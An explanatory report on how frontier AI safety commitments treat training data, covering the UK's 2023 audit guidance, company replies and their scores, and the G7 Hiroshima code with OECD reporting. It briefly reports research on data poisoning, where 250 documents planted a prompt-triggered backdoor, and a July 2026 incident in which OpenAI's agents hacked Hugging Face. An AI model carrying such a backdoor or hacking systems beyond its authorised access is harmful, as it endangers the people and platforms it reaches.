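# Training-data requirements in frontier AI safety frameworks and voluntary commitments

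## Why safety commitments address training data

Training data are the text, images, code and recordings from which an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns. Since 2023, the companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have made public promises about severe risks from those models. They made some of these promises to governments and others in safety frameworks, which are documents describing how a company will assess and reduce such risks. Many of the promises concern only the finished model, but some cover its training data. A developer may promise to audit a dataset before using it, filter out hazardous or illegal material, respect privacy and copyright, or disclose provenance (where the data came from and on what terms).

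The case for starting with training data is that removing harmful material before training acts on the cause of harmful abilities. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) points out that limits on computing power do not address what a model learns, and that tests of a trained model come after it has learned it. The paper also acknowledges that anyone can easily copy a dataset and hide it on a hard drive, and that a large model's abilities do not always trace back to particular training examples. These problems can make even a sensible rule about data very hard to check.

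### What enters a model at each stage

A language model consists of billions of numerical settings, called weights, which training adjusts step by step. Before training, developers collect raw material from across the internet, delete duplicates and filter out some harmful content. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey by more than a hundred experts, this curation can also reduce privacy and copyright violations and remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026).

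Pre-training comes next and is by far the largest stage. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, and each error shifts the weights slightly. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A developer who later finds a bad batch of documents cannot simply delete it from the weights. Removing its influence cleanly means training the model again at full cost.

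Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to typical requests. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results and a penalty for bad ones. The reward can come from people who rate the answers, or from a program that checks whether code runs or a sum is right. The data here are tasks, ratings and scoring rules, so there may be few documents to filter.

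Most developers keep the quantities to themselves. An exception is the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which in *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six models and releases much of the data behind them. Its largest model went through the stages in this order:

| Stage | What enters | Amount in *K2-Horizon* |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature, text in many languages | 15.1 trillion tokens |
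| Mid-training | More carefully curated long documents, reasoning, code, instructions, records of AI agents at work | About 1.9 trillion tokens |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks in five domains, a setting to act in (a search engine, a simulated user), a program that scores the outcome | No comparable token count |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Demonstrations aimed at remaining weaknesses | 330 billion tokens |

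The amount of text used in a training stage is a poor guide to how much that stage influences a model's behavior. Pre-training accounts for about 87% of the tokens counted here, so a data rule confined to that stage covers most of the text, but not the data used in fine-tuning. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models went on to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

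The middle row is hard to write a rule for. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that developers use the word "midtraining" loosely, with no standard definition, so a promise about "pre-training data" may or may not cover those 1.9 trillion tokens. Synthetic data, or text generated by software, is another gap. The K2 Team produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of it for pre-training, and a rule about respecting website owners' wishes hardly applies to text that was never on a website.

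### Four concerns behind the rules

Of the concerns about training data, dangerous knowledge is the closest to the severe risks in safety frameworks. A model trained on thousands of papers about how pathogens spread could help a novice with bad intentions, even though each paper may be legal and useful to vaccine researchers. The 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all put stronger safeguards on new models that year because they could not rule out, through their own tests, that the models could help with biological weapons. Experiments in filtering hazardous material out of training data have given promising results. But datasets are so large that no developer can be sure of having found every hazardous passage, and some hazardous skills are also ones customers pay for, such as coding, which is useful for both attacking and defending computer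 networks.

Illegal or abusive content in training data is a problem before any model exists. A program that copies images from across the web can pick up child sexual abuse material (CSAM), leaving the developer in possession of records of crimes. Users can also generate CSAM with a finished model, and the 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues identifies modified image generators with freely downloadable weights as the most common tools for doing so. Removing CSAM from the dataset addresses the developer's possession of it but does not guarantee that users can't generate more with the model.

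Personal data and copyright raise a question of permission. A transcript of a private video call may contain nothing dangerous, but the people on the call never agreed to its use. Hausenloy and colleagues mention speculation that companies could train on such transcripts. A developer can lawfully train on a novel under licence but may be sued for using it without one. Filtering by topic cannot separate permitted from unpermitted uses of the same text, so developers have to check the data's provenance. Attackers could cause further harm by extracting private material from the trained model, which researchers have shown is possible.

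The last concern is integrity, meaning whether the data are what they appear to be. Errors can be innocent, such as an outdated medical page, or deliberate, as in data poisoning. In research that Bengio and colleagues cite in 2025, as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to make a model misbehave when given a specific prompt, regardless of the model's size. If each document were a thousand tokens long, 250 of them would make up about one part in sixty million of the pre-training text of the largest K2-Horizon model. A random sample would almost certainly miss them. An audit that works well enough for common kinds of abuse or bias can therefore be nearly useless against poisoning.

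The concerns can also conflict with each other and with usefulness. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of racist text, which a developer may want to remove from the data even though a model may need to be trained on it to recognise it. They would require developers to report their datasets so that outsiders can see these choices, rather than propose one definition of harmful content for everybody.

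### Five kinds of instrument

Rules on training data turn up in texts with very different authority.

- A developer's own framework. The company writes it and can rewrite it. At least 12 companies had one by late 2025, by the count of Bengio and colleagues, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and models acting on their own. The elements they list as common are evaluations, capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards), security and mitigations. Control of training data is not on that list.
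- A pledge to a government. Officials and companies settle the wording together, and signatories make the promise in public. The government can embarrass a company that breaks it, but it has no fine to impose under the pledge itself.
- An international code. Several governments agree on conduct that they expect of developers, and companies choose whether to take part. The G7's Hiroshima process is of this kind.
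- A technical standard. A standards body turns a general aim into a procedure that an auditor can repeat. Standards and frameworks have developed separately enough that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) sets out to map the gaps and conflicts between them.
- A statute. A legislature imposes the duty whether or not the company agrees, and a regulator or court can enforce it.

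A voluntary commitment can gain legal force when a statute refers to it or when a legislature copies its substance into a new law. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, for example, is voluntary, but a developer can follow it to show compliance with the AI Act. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve company frameworks, finds that they too are becoming more important because legislation now makes use of them.

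Consumer-protection law can also help enforce commitments about training data. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive practices, so a company that falsely tells customers it removes private data risks a case over that statement, even if no law required the removal. Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* describes a July 2026 proposal to widen this power beyond plain misstatements about a product by treating some hidden steering of a model's answers as deceptive. The proposal is guidance about outputs and would not require companies to filter data. The existing rule against false statements matters more for promises about data, but it works only if the promise is specific enough to be false.

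### From the 2023 pledges to 2026

- July 2023: leading AI companies make a first set of voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies join on 12 September, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presents the pledges as a "bridge to government action".
- October and November 2023: the UK government publishes guidance on safety processes for frontier AI, then hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
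- 21 May 2024: at the AI Seoul Summit, the UK and South Korea announce the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Of the 16 first signatories, nine are American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI). The other seven are Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France, Cohere from Canada and Zhipu.ai from China.
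- 7 February 2025: Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai join the Seoul commitments, as MLex (2025) reports, which brings the number to 20 just before the next summit, in Paris.
- July 2025: the EU's Code of Practice appears. The number of companies with safety frameworks more than doubles over the year.
- 29 September 2026: President Trump and the heads of six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes as a voluntary set of internal controls, outside evaluation and board oversight. The companies later agree to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

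### Five questions for every case

Comparing texts this different requires a common set of questions: which harm the data rule addresses, which stage of training it covers, how strong the wording is, what evidence the developer must produce, and what follows from a breach.

Small changes in wording alter what a company has promised about its training data. A developer that writes "We may filter weapons information from our pre-training data" has committed to nothing, because the statement is true whether or not it filters. "We filter" is a factual claim that can be false, but outsiders cannot test it without access to the data, and a developer that removed only ten web pages could honestly make it. "We will publish the results of filtering" is easier to check, because anyone can see if no results appear. However, the developer could keep that promise by publishing only the share of documents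 removed, which does not show how much hazardous text the filter missed. A stronger promise would also specify the date, the method and the error rate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review of twelve companies, finds the same problem across whole frameworks, where vague commitments make it hard to determine whether companies have kept them.

Many later frameworks descend from the Seoul commitments. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), refers to "severe risks" from frontier models in general and does not mention hazardous, illegal, private or poisoned data. Signatories undertake to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". Read broadly, this wording could include a data audit, but it does not require one. The mitigations named as examples are changes to a model's behaviour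 and security for its weights.

Other parts of the commitments are worded more firmly. Signatories will set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep risks below them. Each company must also publish a safety framework and report publicly on how it carries out the commitments, except where that would increase risk or disclose sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree. Details of a training dataset could easily fall under the second exception, though signatories should still share what they withhold with trusted actors such as their home governments.

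The text provides no penalty for a breach. Four major developers had promised earlier, at Bletchley, to open their systems to testing before release, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute the promised access.

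## The UK's 2023 guidance on auditing training data

The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) advises the few companies building frontier AI on nine safety processes. The government published it on 27 October, five days before the Bletchley Park summit. Six of the processes match promises that leading companies had made in July, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour and protecting their weights. The government added "data input controls and audits", along with monitoring for misuse, because it expected risk management to need more than the companies had promised.

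Auditing data is useful partly because a developer deciding whether to build a model has no model to test yet, and the planned training data is one of the few things it can examine. The government wanted companies to use audit results in their risk assessments before development as well as before release.

The guidance was voluntary. The government called it a potential menu, said it was not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies, and left companies to judge which practices applied to them. It also warned that some practices might prove infeasible or undesirable. No company agreed to follow the instructions, and there is no penalty for ignoring them, although some can sound firm ("Audit datasets for...").

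In September 2023 the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies. This was a request for disclosure, so a company could satisfy it by honestly reporting that it did very little. According to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, six companies published replies on the same day as the guidance: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The government's page of replies also lists a seventh, Inflection.

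### The four practices

The government's advice on data follows a dataset from collection to inspection by outsiders.

Before collecting data, a developer should establish its legal basis for processing the data and work out which copyright rules apply. It should also consider data minimisation, which means collecting no more than the purpose requires. One method is data pruning, or discarding the less useful examples, which the government says can improve a model while reducing the amount of pre-training data. Minimisation conflicts with the practice of gathering trillions of tokens, though, and the guidance recommends it only "where possible".

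The next step is an audit before training begins. It should cover pre-training data, the smaller but influential datasets used in fine-tuning, and the datasets behind classifiers (programs that sort material into categories, such as harmful and harmless). The government also wanted developers to audit the data that customers use to fine-tune models, while protecting the customers' privacy. Otherwise, a customer could fine-tune harmful behaviour back into a model whose developer had carefully cleaned its own data.

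Nobody can read a frontier dataset from end to end, so the guidance suggests using automated classifiers and filters, with people to check their results. Auditors should first assess the overall composition of the data, including its sources, provenance and quality. They should then look for five kinds of material:

- Information that could strengthen dangerous capabilities, such as material on weapons manufacturing or terrorism.
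- Private or sensitive information, including names, addresses and security vulnerabilities, which users might later extract from the model.
- Biases, such as imbalanced data that makes a system less accurate for people with certain characteristics.
- Harmful content, including CSAM, hate speech and online abuse.
- Misinformation, because inaccurate training data makes inaccurate answers more likely.

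A general reviewer may not recognise a passage that would help someone make a biological weapon, so the government suggests consulting biosecurity experts. The list is broad but leaves out deliberate data poisoning. An auditor looking for misinformation might catch some poisoned documents by chance, but could miss those that contain no false statements.

Where the targeted checks fall short, the government offers a cruder measure: the amount and variety of data, which it calls "simple, reliable predictors of risk". This could help separate a frontier model from a small specialised one. It is less useful for comparing two frontier models, since both will have been trained on enormous and varied datasets.

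Developers should also document the results. The guidance points to datasheets for datasets, a standard form for describing how a dataset was created and what it contains. If tests on a finished model later reveal a dangerous ability, developers can use these records to see how far the training data contributed.

The third practice is acting on what the audit finds. The guidance recommends removing data only "where appropriate" and sets no threshold for how much hazardous text requires action. A developer might instead add data, for example to better represent a group that barely appears in the dataset. It might also keep some harmful material, label it, and use it in fine-tuning to teach the model to refuse related requests. A company that follows the guidance could therefore be storing dangerous text, which the government advises keeping secure.

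Finally, developers should let outsiders examine their data. Training data is valuable intellectual property, so the government suggests giving independent auditors access through privacy-preserving tools, or giving them a synthetic dataset with the sensitive information removed. An auditor could use the synthetic dataset to examine the developer's methods, but not to confirm that the real dataset is free of private records. The government also proposes publishing high-level information about data sources, audit procedures and steps to reduce risk in transparency reports. Regulators and auditors could receive more detail. Some secrecy makes sense even apart from commercial interests, because criminals could also use a tool that finds private information in a large dataset.

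### What an audit cannot establish

The government acknowledged weaknesses in its advice. Researchers have only limited techniques for working out how particular data affects a model or for filtering out specific material. Removing information from a dataset also does not always stop a model from inferring it. For example, a model that has learned a lot of ordinary chemistry might work out a step that appears nowhere in its training data.

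For these reasons the UK Government presents data curation as an additional layer of defence, alongside fine-tuning and filters on a model's answers. A clean audit can show only that a developer looked for certain material and did not find it. The developer still has to test the finished model before claiming that it lacks a dangerous ability. Similarly, finding weapons information in a dataset does not establish that the model can use it.

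### What the companies answered

The government's question to companies about data was narrower than its guidance. Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) reproduces the question above the company's answer. The government wrote that data raises concerns of "privacy, copyright, and bias, among others" and asked how companies collect, curate and manage access to data, from pre-training to deployment. It didn't mention weapons information or ask for the results of any audit. Companies also started answering before the guidance came out. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) refers to a letter of 5 October, three weeks earlier. The government shared the guidance with companies before publishing it, but some of the gaps in their answers are probably due to the question.

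Google DeepMind (2023) gave the clearest description of an internal process. A team that wants to use data for research, including for pre-training or fine-tuning a frontier model, submits a "data ingestion request" to a dedicated data team. This starts a review of the data's origins, content and licence, with input from research, ethics, security, commercial and legal staff. The reviewers also check that whoever collected the data followed the company's AI principles. They may require changes, such as filtering to comply with the law. If they approve the request, the data team catalogues and stores the data and controls who can use it, and the teams involved document the review.

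This process requires a decision before training, as the guidance recommends, and creates records that an auditor could later inspect. But everyone in the process works for Google DeepMind, and the company does not state its standard for approval or how often reviewers reject a dataset, so outsiders cannot tell whether they ever reject one.

Amazon described a similar check in less detail. Its cloud business reviews datasets for bias, toxicity, legal problems and quality before adding them to the training data for its Titan models. In the section on monitoring for misuse, Amazon also says it takes steps to screen out pre-training data that could make its models less reliable or safe. That could cover weapons information, but the wording is too general to tell. Much of the rest of the reply is about security. Amazon encrypts training data, restricts access to it and treats it as confidential,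 which protects it from theft but also prevents outsiders from checking the review.

OpenAI (2023) was more specific about what it removes. The vast majority of its training data came from public internet pages, and the rest came from material licensed from other organisations and information from users and human trainers. The company did not seek out material behind paywalls, and it filtered out hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that mainly compile personal information. Someone with access to the dataset could test these claims because they refer to particular kinds of content.

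OpenAI's examples of what it filters do not include information about weapons. This is odd because, in the same document's section on testing, OpenAI concludes that a key risk of GPT-4 was its ability to produce public but hard-to-find information about weapons, in some cases saving a researcher several hours. If the risk comes from public information, the public web pages in the training data are an obvious place to intervene. The list was not exhaustive, so OpenAI may have filtered such material without mentioning it, but the safeguards it describes against dangerous use mostly act on the trained model.

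Microsoft relied on its Responsible AI Standard, a set of internal rules for all its AI systems. Under these rules, product teams "may be required" to assess whether datasets are large enough, suitable for their purpose and inclusive. The phrase doesn't specify which teams must do so or when. Much of the answer then explains where the company stores customers' data, how customers can delete it, and that a model fine-tuned by one customer is not available to others. These details have little to do with the contents of the original model's training data.

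On copyright, OpenAI and Microsoft pointed to ways for rights holders to keep their material out of training data. A website owner can use robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers, to tell them not to access the site. OpenAI also offered a form for artists who wanted to withhold images from future versions of its image generator, DALL-E. These arrangements rely on owners to opt out, which requires them to know that the crawler exists. Blocking a crawler also does not remove pages that a company has already collected from its existing datasets.

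Microsoft also promised business customers that if someone sued them for copyright infringement over the output of one of its Copilot assistants, it would defend them and pay any damages, provided they had used the built-in filters. The promise doesn't change what the model was trained on, and authors whose work was used in training receive money under it only if they sue and win.

Anthropic's answer is the most unusual of the six because the academics who reviewed it thought the company had read the question as covering only user data. They found no details of how it collected or audited its training datasets. The question mentioned pre-training, but it also asked about data used to "operate" models, which could have been confusing. Meta (2023) based its reply on its White House commitments, which had no equivalent of the data audit. The reviewers thought the reply's main weaknesses were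 in security and misuse rather than data.

In their data sections, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI do not mention removing weapons information, although the government put it first on its list for auditors. The companies describe the kinds of checks they said they ran in 2023, but give no figures for how much data they removed or how much harmful material their filters missed, so readers cannot tell how well any of the checks worked.

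### Scoring the answers

Fifteen reviewers soon compared the replies with the guidance. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge published the results in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues. The reviewers scored each company's policy against the 42 practices in the guidance's nine processes. A company received 2 points if its policy met a practice, 1 if it might, and 0 if it did not. At least two people independently assigned and checked each score, and the reviewers converted each company's total out of 84 to a percentage.

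| Company | Score | Where the reviewers say it lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Data input controls and audits |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Planning safeguards for more capable models |
| Microsoft | 75% | Planning safeguards for more capable models |
| OpenAI | 74% | Planning safeguards for more capable models |
| Amazon | 58% | Reporting on models and sharing information |
| Meta | 48% | Security and preventing misuse |

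The company with the highest score did worst on data, relative to its other answers. This can happen because data accounts for only four of the 42 practices, or 8 of the 84 points. A company could score zero on data, get full marks on everything else, and still finish above 90%, which the reviewers counted as an A. The individual scores are therefore a better guide to training-data practices than the ranking. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a later study, gives its criteria different weights, which at least makes its priorities explicit.

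The percentages also mix clear answers with unclear ones. A company that received a "maybe" on every practice would score 50% without definitely meeting any of them. Anthropic's score of 82% therefore does not mean that it met 82% of the practices. Google DeepMind and Microsoft tied on 75%, even though one described a specific approval process for training data and the other described assessments teams might have to carry out.

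Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues found that none of the six companies met the practice of inviting outsiders to assess input data and sharing information from audits. This fits the companies' answers, which describe internal checks. This finding matters most for the rest of the review because, without outside access, the reviewers could score only the companies' own descriptions.

Scoring published text can reveal what a company is willing to say in public and can embarrass it into saying more, but it cannot distinguish a company that audits its data without saying so from one that does no audit. Anthropic's low marks on data could reflect poor practice, a misread question, or both. A well-written policy also earns full marks whether or not anyone follows it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues called their work a rapid review and published the scoring spreadsheet so that readers could change the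 scores. They also noted that all six companies met the practice of conducting safety research, and suggested that the government had worded it too loosely.

The label "best practice" for these 42 items can fairly be questioned. In its announcement, the UK Government wrote that the field had not yet established best practices for frontier AI safety, and that it was publishing emerging ones to inform the discussion. A low score meant that a company's public account covered less of the government's list than its competitors' accounts did, not that the company had broken a promise.

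### Follow-up from 2024 to 2026

There is no public sign that the government assessed the six data answers itself or asked for a second round. In October 2023 it suggested that its new AI Safety Institute could continue the discussion of company policies, and it expected to update the guidance regularly. As of May 2026 the online guidance still had only its original date. The page of company replies now has a banner marking it as a publication of the previous Conservative government.

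In its February 2024 response to a consultation on AI regulation, the UK Government reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic supported its approach. Their support is evidence of good relations but does not show how they handled their data. After the Seoul commitments in May, companies began putting their policies into safety frameworks instead, though OpenAI (2025) still linked to its 2023 reply in an update on voluntary commitments before the Paris summit.

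In February 2025, the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Coulter (2025) reported in *UK drops 'safety' in AI Security Institute rebrand* that the Labour government had moved away from calls to regulate AI since taking office in 2024. The same week, Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration, citing concerns about global governance and national security (Fortune, 2025).

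The institute did gain access to some company data. In December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) announced a broader partnership that included sharing its proprietary models, data and ideas, which it presented as a way to speed up joint research, not as an audit of its training data. Anthropic had gone further in some respects. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the company said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, along with internal security information and data from its classifiers. The 2023 guidance does recommend auditing classifier datasets, but these researchers were trying to get around the model's protections, which gave them no particular reason to check the pre-training data for private records or copyrighted books.

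This access was also voluntary, and in September 2026 Anthropic withheld its latest model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute's pre-release testing. The Cabinet Office told the Financial Times that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic. eWeek reported that neither side had said whether British researchers would receive the model later.

The UK Parliament published a letter to the government after OpenAI's agents hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The writer asked what reporting requirements apply to such incidents, whether they are adequate, and how confident ministers were in developers' safety testing before release.

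## The G7 code of conduct and its public reports

After the UK government's questions to companies in 2023, the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large industrial democracies, set up a system for questioning companies every year. Its leaders started talks on generative AI at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, and in December their governments approved a package that included the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The code sets out 11 actions for organisations that build the most advanced AI systems. It is voluntary, and the G7 presents it as interim guidance while governments work on more lasting and detailed rules.

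### What the code says about data

Action 11, the last in the code, covers data. Its heading calls for "appropriate data input measures" and protection of personal data and intellectual property. The G7 encourages organisations to manage the quality of their data, including training data, to reduce harmful bias. It suggests transparency, privacy-preserving training techniques, or testing and fine-tuning so that a system does not reveal confidential information. It also encourages "appropriate safeguards" to respect privacy and intellectual property rights, including copyright, and adds that organisations should comply with the law.

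The word "appropriate" appears four times in this passage, and the G7 does not define it. A company could call its checks appropriate whether it examined a thousand documents or its entire dataset. The passage uses "should" instead of "are encouraged to" only in the reminder to obey the law, which companies already have to do.

The code does not specify whether a company needs permission to train on a book, which is the copyright question that authors and developers disagree about most. Buying a licence, honouring opt-out requests, or only stopping the model from reciting the text could each count as an appropriate safeguard. It is unclear whether the code calls for anything more in a country whose law allows training without permission.

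The suggested privacy measures mostly concern leaks from the finished model. For example, a developer could leave thousands of home addresses in a training dataset without the residents' consent, fine-tune the model to refuse requests for addresses, and cite one of the code's own examples as justification. Privacy-preserving training can go further, for instance by adding random noise during training so that no single record has much effect on the weights, but the G7 offers this only as an option.

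Dangerous knowledge comes under Action 1 rather than Action 11. Under Action 1, organisations test their systems for risks that include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. To support this testing, developers "should seek to enable traceability" of their datasets, which is similar to the UK guidance's advice to keep records. Unlike the UK government, the G7 does not call for an audit before training. The code also omits CSAM and data poisoning.

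Action 3 calls for a public report on every significant new system but does not list training data among the examples of what to include. Action 7 uses "provenance" to mean marking AI-generated content, not recording where training data came from.

### How the reporting system developed

The G7 promised in the code to develop ways to monitor whether organisations followed it. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) explains that the G7 gave this job to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental policy forum. The OECD tested a questionnaire in the summer of 2024. Participants wanted fewer repetitive questions and clearer terms, and some worried about the confidentiality of their answers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima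 Process*.

The OECD launched the reporting framework on 7 February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, and published the first 19 reports that April. The number of participants then grew slowly, to 20 by June 2025 and 25 by 1 May 2026, according to *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き*, a guide for prospective participants from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2026). The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* web page gives 25 as the number of reports in its 2025 analysis, but the abstract of that analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, gives 20.

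The 25 participants include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers. Nine are Japanese companies and one is a preparatory school in South Korea, so the total is a poor indication of how many frontier developers have described their training data.

### The questions about data

An organisation fills in an online form with 39 questions in seven sections, which the OECD estimates takes three to four hours. The OECD then publishes the answers in full. Five questions in the first version deal mainly with data. They cover:

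- how the organisation promotes data quality and reduces harmful bias, "including in training and data collection processes";
- how it protects intellectual property, "including copyright-protected content";
- how it protects privacy and prevents its systems from "divulging confidential or sensitive data";
- whether it discloses privacy policies for personal data, users' prompts and the systems' outputs;
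- whether it provides information about the sources of its training data, "as appropriate", including how it obtained annotations (the labels that people add to data).

A company could answer either of the "whether" questions with just "yes". The "how" questions require a description, but a company can choose to describe whatever it does best. None of the five questions covers how much data a company removed, what it was looking for, or how much its filters missed. None covers weapons information either.

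The OECD understandably tells organisations not to submit confidential or proprietary data, since the answers are public. But many developers treat the contents of their training datasets as trade secrets, so a company can follow the instructions and still leave out most of what an auditor would want to know.

### Amazon's answers

Amazon's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) focuses on the company's Nova models. In its answer on quality and bias, Amazon names training data and filters on prompts and responses as its two main controls over how a model behaves. It says it pre-trains the models on "curated data" from licensed, proprietary, open-source and publicly available sources, but doesn't explain what the curation involves. Much of the answer describes how the finished system handles a user's prompt.

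Two years earlier, Amazon had told the UK government that it reviewed datasets before training on them. The new answer does not mention such a review, although it would be relevant to the question. Amazon may well still do it, but readers of the newer document learn less about the company's data checks.

Amazon's answer on copyright is mainly about protecting its customers. The company promises them uncapped protection if someone claims that a Nova model's output infringes intellectual property, and its standard terms also cover claims about the data used to train the model. Customers could enforce these promises, but like Microsoft's in 2023, they do not show whether Amazon had permission to use a particular book.

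Amazon's most specific statement about training data, in its privacy answer, is that it does not train Nova on the prompts or responses of customers who use Bedrock, its cloud service for accessing AI models. It cites the relevant clause in its terms of service. The statement excludes an identifiable source of data, so it is specific enough for a customer to hold Amazon to it. The answer does not cover personal information on the public web pages that Amazon may have used for pre-training.

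Asked whether it provides information about data sources, Amazon replied yes and referred to its service cards and technical documentation in a single sentence.

### How other companies answer

The Japanese guide describes what other participants reported, without naming them. It also suggests what new participants might write, so an example in the guide does not prove that a company follows the practice. The guide still gives some idea of what a more detailed answer than Amazon's could contain.

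| Subject | Examples in the Japanese guide | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Quality and bias | Filter out discriminatory data; use human feedback in training; monitor fairness after release | Curated data; fine-tuning and human feedback; filters on prompts and responses |
| Copyright | Filter out illegal content; respect opt-outs in robots.txt; remove duplicates; check outputs for similarity to existing works | Protect customers against infringement claims |
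| Privacy | Encrypt or anonymise data; promise in contracts not to train on personal data | Keep Bedrock prompts and responses out of training; avoid responding to requests for private information |
| Data sources | Publish details in model cards or technical reports, or give fuller details only to customers | Service cards and technical documentation |

The copyright examples are the most concrete, and they apply at different stages. Respecting robots.txt can keep a page out of the dataset. Removing duplicates makes a model less likely to memorise a passage, because models tend to memorise text that appears many times in their training data. Checking outputs can stop the model from reproducing a song's lyrics, but the lyrics remain in the training data. The last two measures don't help an author who objects to the training itself.

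The ministry means the guide to help newcomers, and it probably does, but its examples could also make the reports less informative as evidence. A new participant can copy a plausible list of practices from the guide, and its report will look much like that of a company that actually follows them.

### What reviewers found

The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an early analysis of the first 19 reports, found large differences between companies and calls transparency about training data "inconsistent". Developers of some models with freely downloadable weights documented their data thoroughly, while others were less forthcoming, especially companies that sell to other businesses. Some organisations let website owners opt out of data collection, and others relied on privacy filters and contracts.

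The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, which covers 20 reports, adds that companies use data filtering as a technical safeguard and data minimisation to protect privacy. It does not report how many companies do either or what they filter. "Data filtering" could mean removing spam, copyrighted novels or instructions for making nerve gas, so the finding is little evidence that companies filter data to reduce the severe risks covered by safety frameworks.

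Companies that sell to other businesses often share information about their models privately, and the Japanese guide notes that some give customers more detail about data sources than they publish. A bank choosing a model might therefore know far more about its training data than a researcher or an author. Information shared this way doesn't help anyone else check a public commitment.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of 24 reports, interviews, and a survey that drew 110 responses. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Most answers were high-level and hard to verify, and few included figures such as error rates. On privacy, companies tended to confirm that they had policies without explaining, for example, how they obscured personal details in training data. Most also did not clearly distinguish current practices from planned ones.

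The reports are hard to compare partly because they differ in scope. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 reports on company-wide practices, 10 that mixed these with details of particular models, and one that took a more model-specific approach. Scope matters for data because a company trains different models on different datasets. The statement "We filter our training data" could be true of a company's newest model and false of one that customers still use.

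About a third of the reports relied heavily on links to other documents. Some companies used links to add detail, but others used them in place of an answer. A company can later change or delete the linked page, which makes it hard to establish what the company claimed when it submitted the report. Bogen and colleagues also noticed that companies under intense public scrutiny could give less detail than their resources allowed, because they preferred to direct readers to documents they had already prepared.

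### What the OECD checks

Companies write the reports about themselves, and the OECD checks very little of the content. Under the terms in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm that the submitting organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question, and that its links work. They "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". If a company claimed to have removed every private address from its dataset, the OECD would not check whether this was true.

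Each organisation must attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and the OECD may ask for supporting information that it does not publish. In return, the OECD lists the organisation's name, logo and report on its website, but states that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code.

The OECD may remove an organisation from the list if it gives inaccurate information, acts inconsistently with its report, ignores a request for more information, or goes more than a year without reporting. But someone would first have to discover the inaccuracy, and checking submissions for completeness won't reveal a false claim about a secret dataset. A leak, a court case or an investigation by journalists might. Losing the listing would also matter little to a company like Google, though it could matter more to a start-up that uses the listing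 to win customers.

The annual requirement is not very firm either. Under the pilot's terms, organisations must report every year to stay on the list, but in its announcement of the final version, the OECD only invites them to update their reports annually (OECD, 2026).

### The case for reporting without verification

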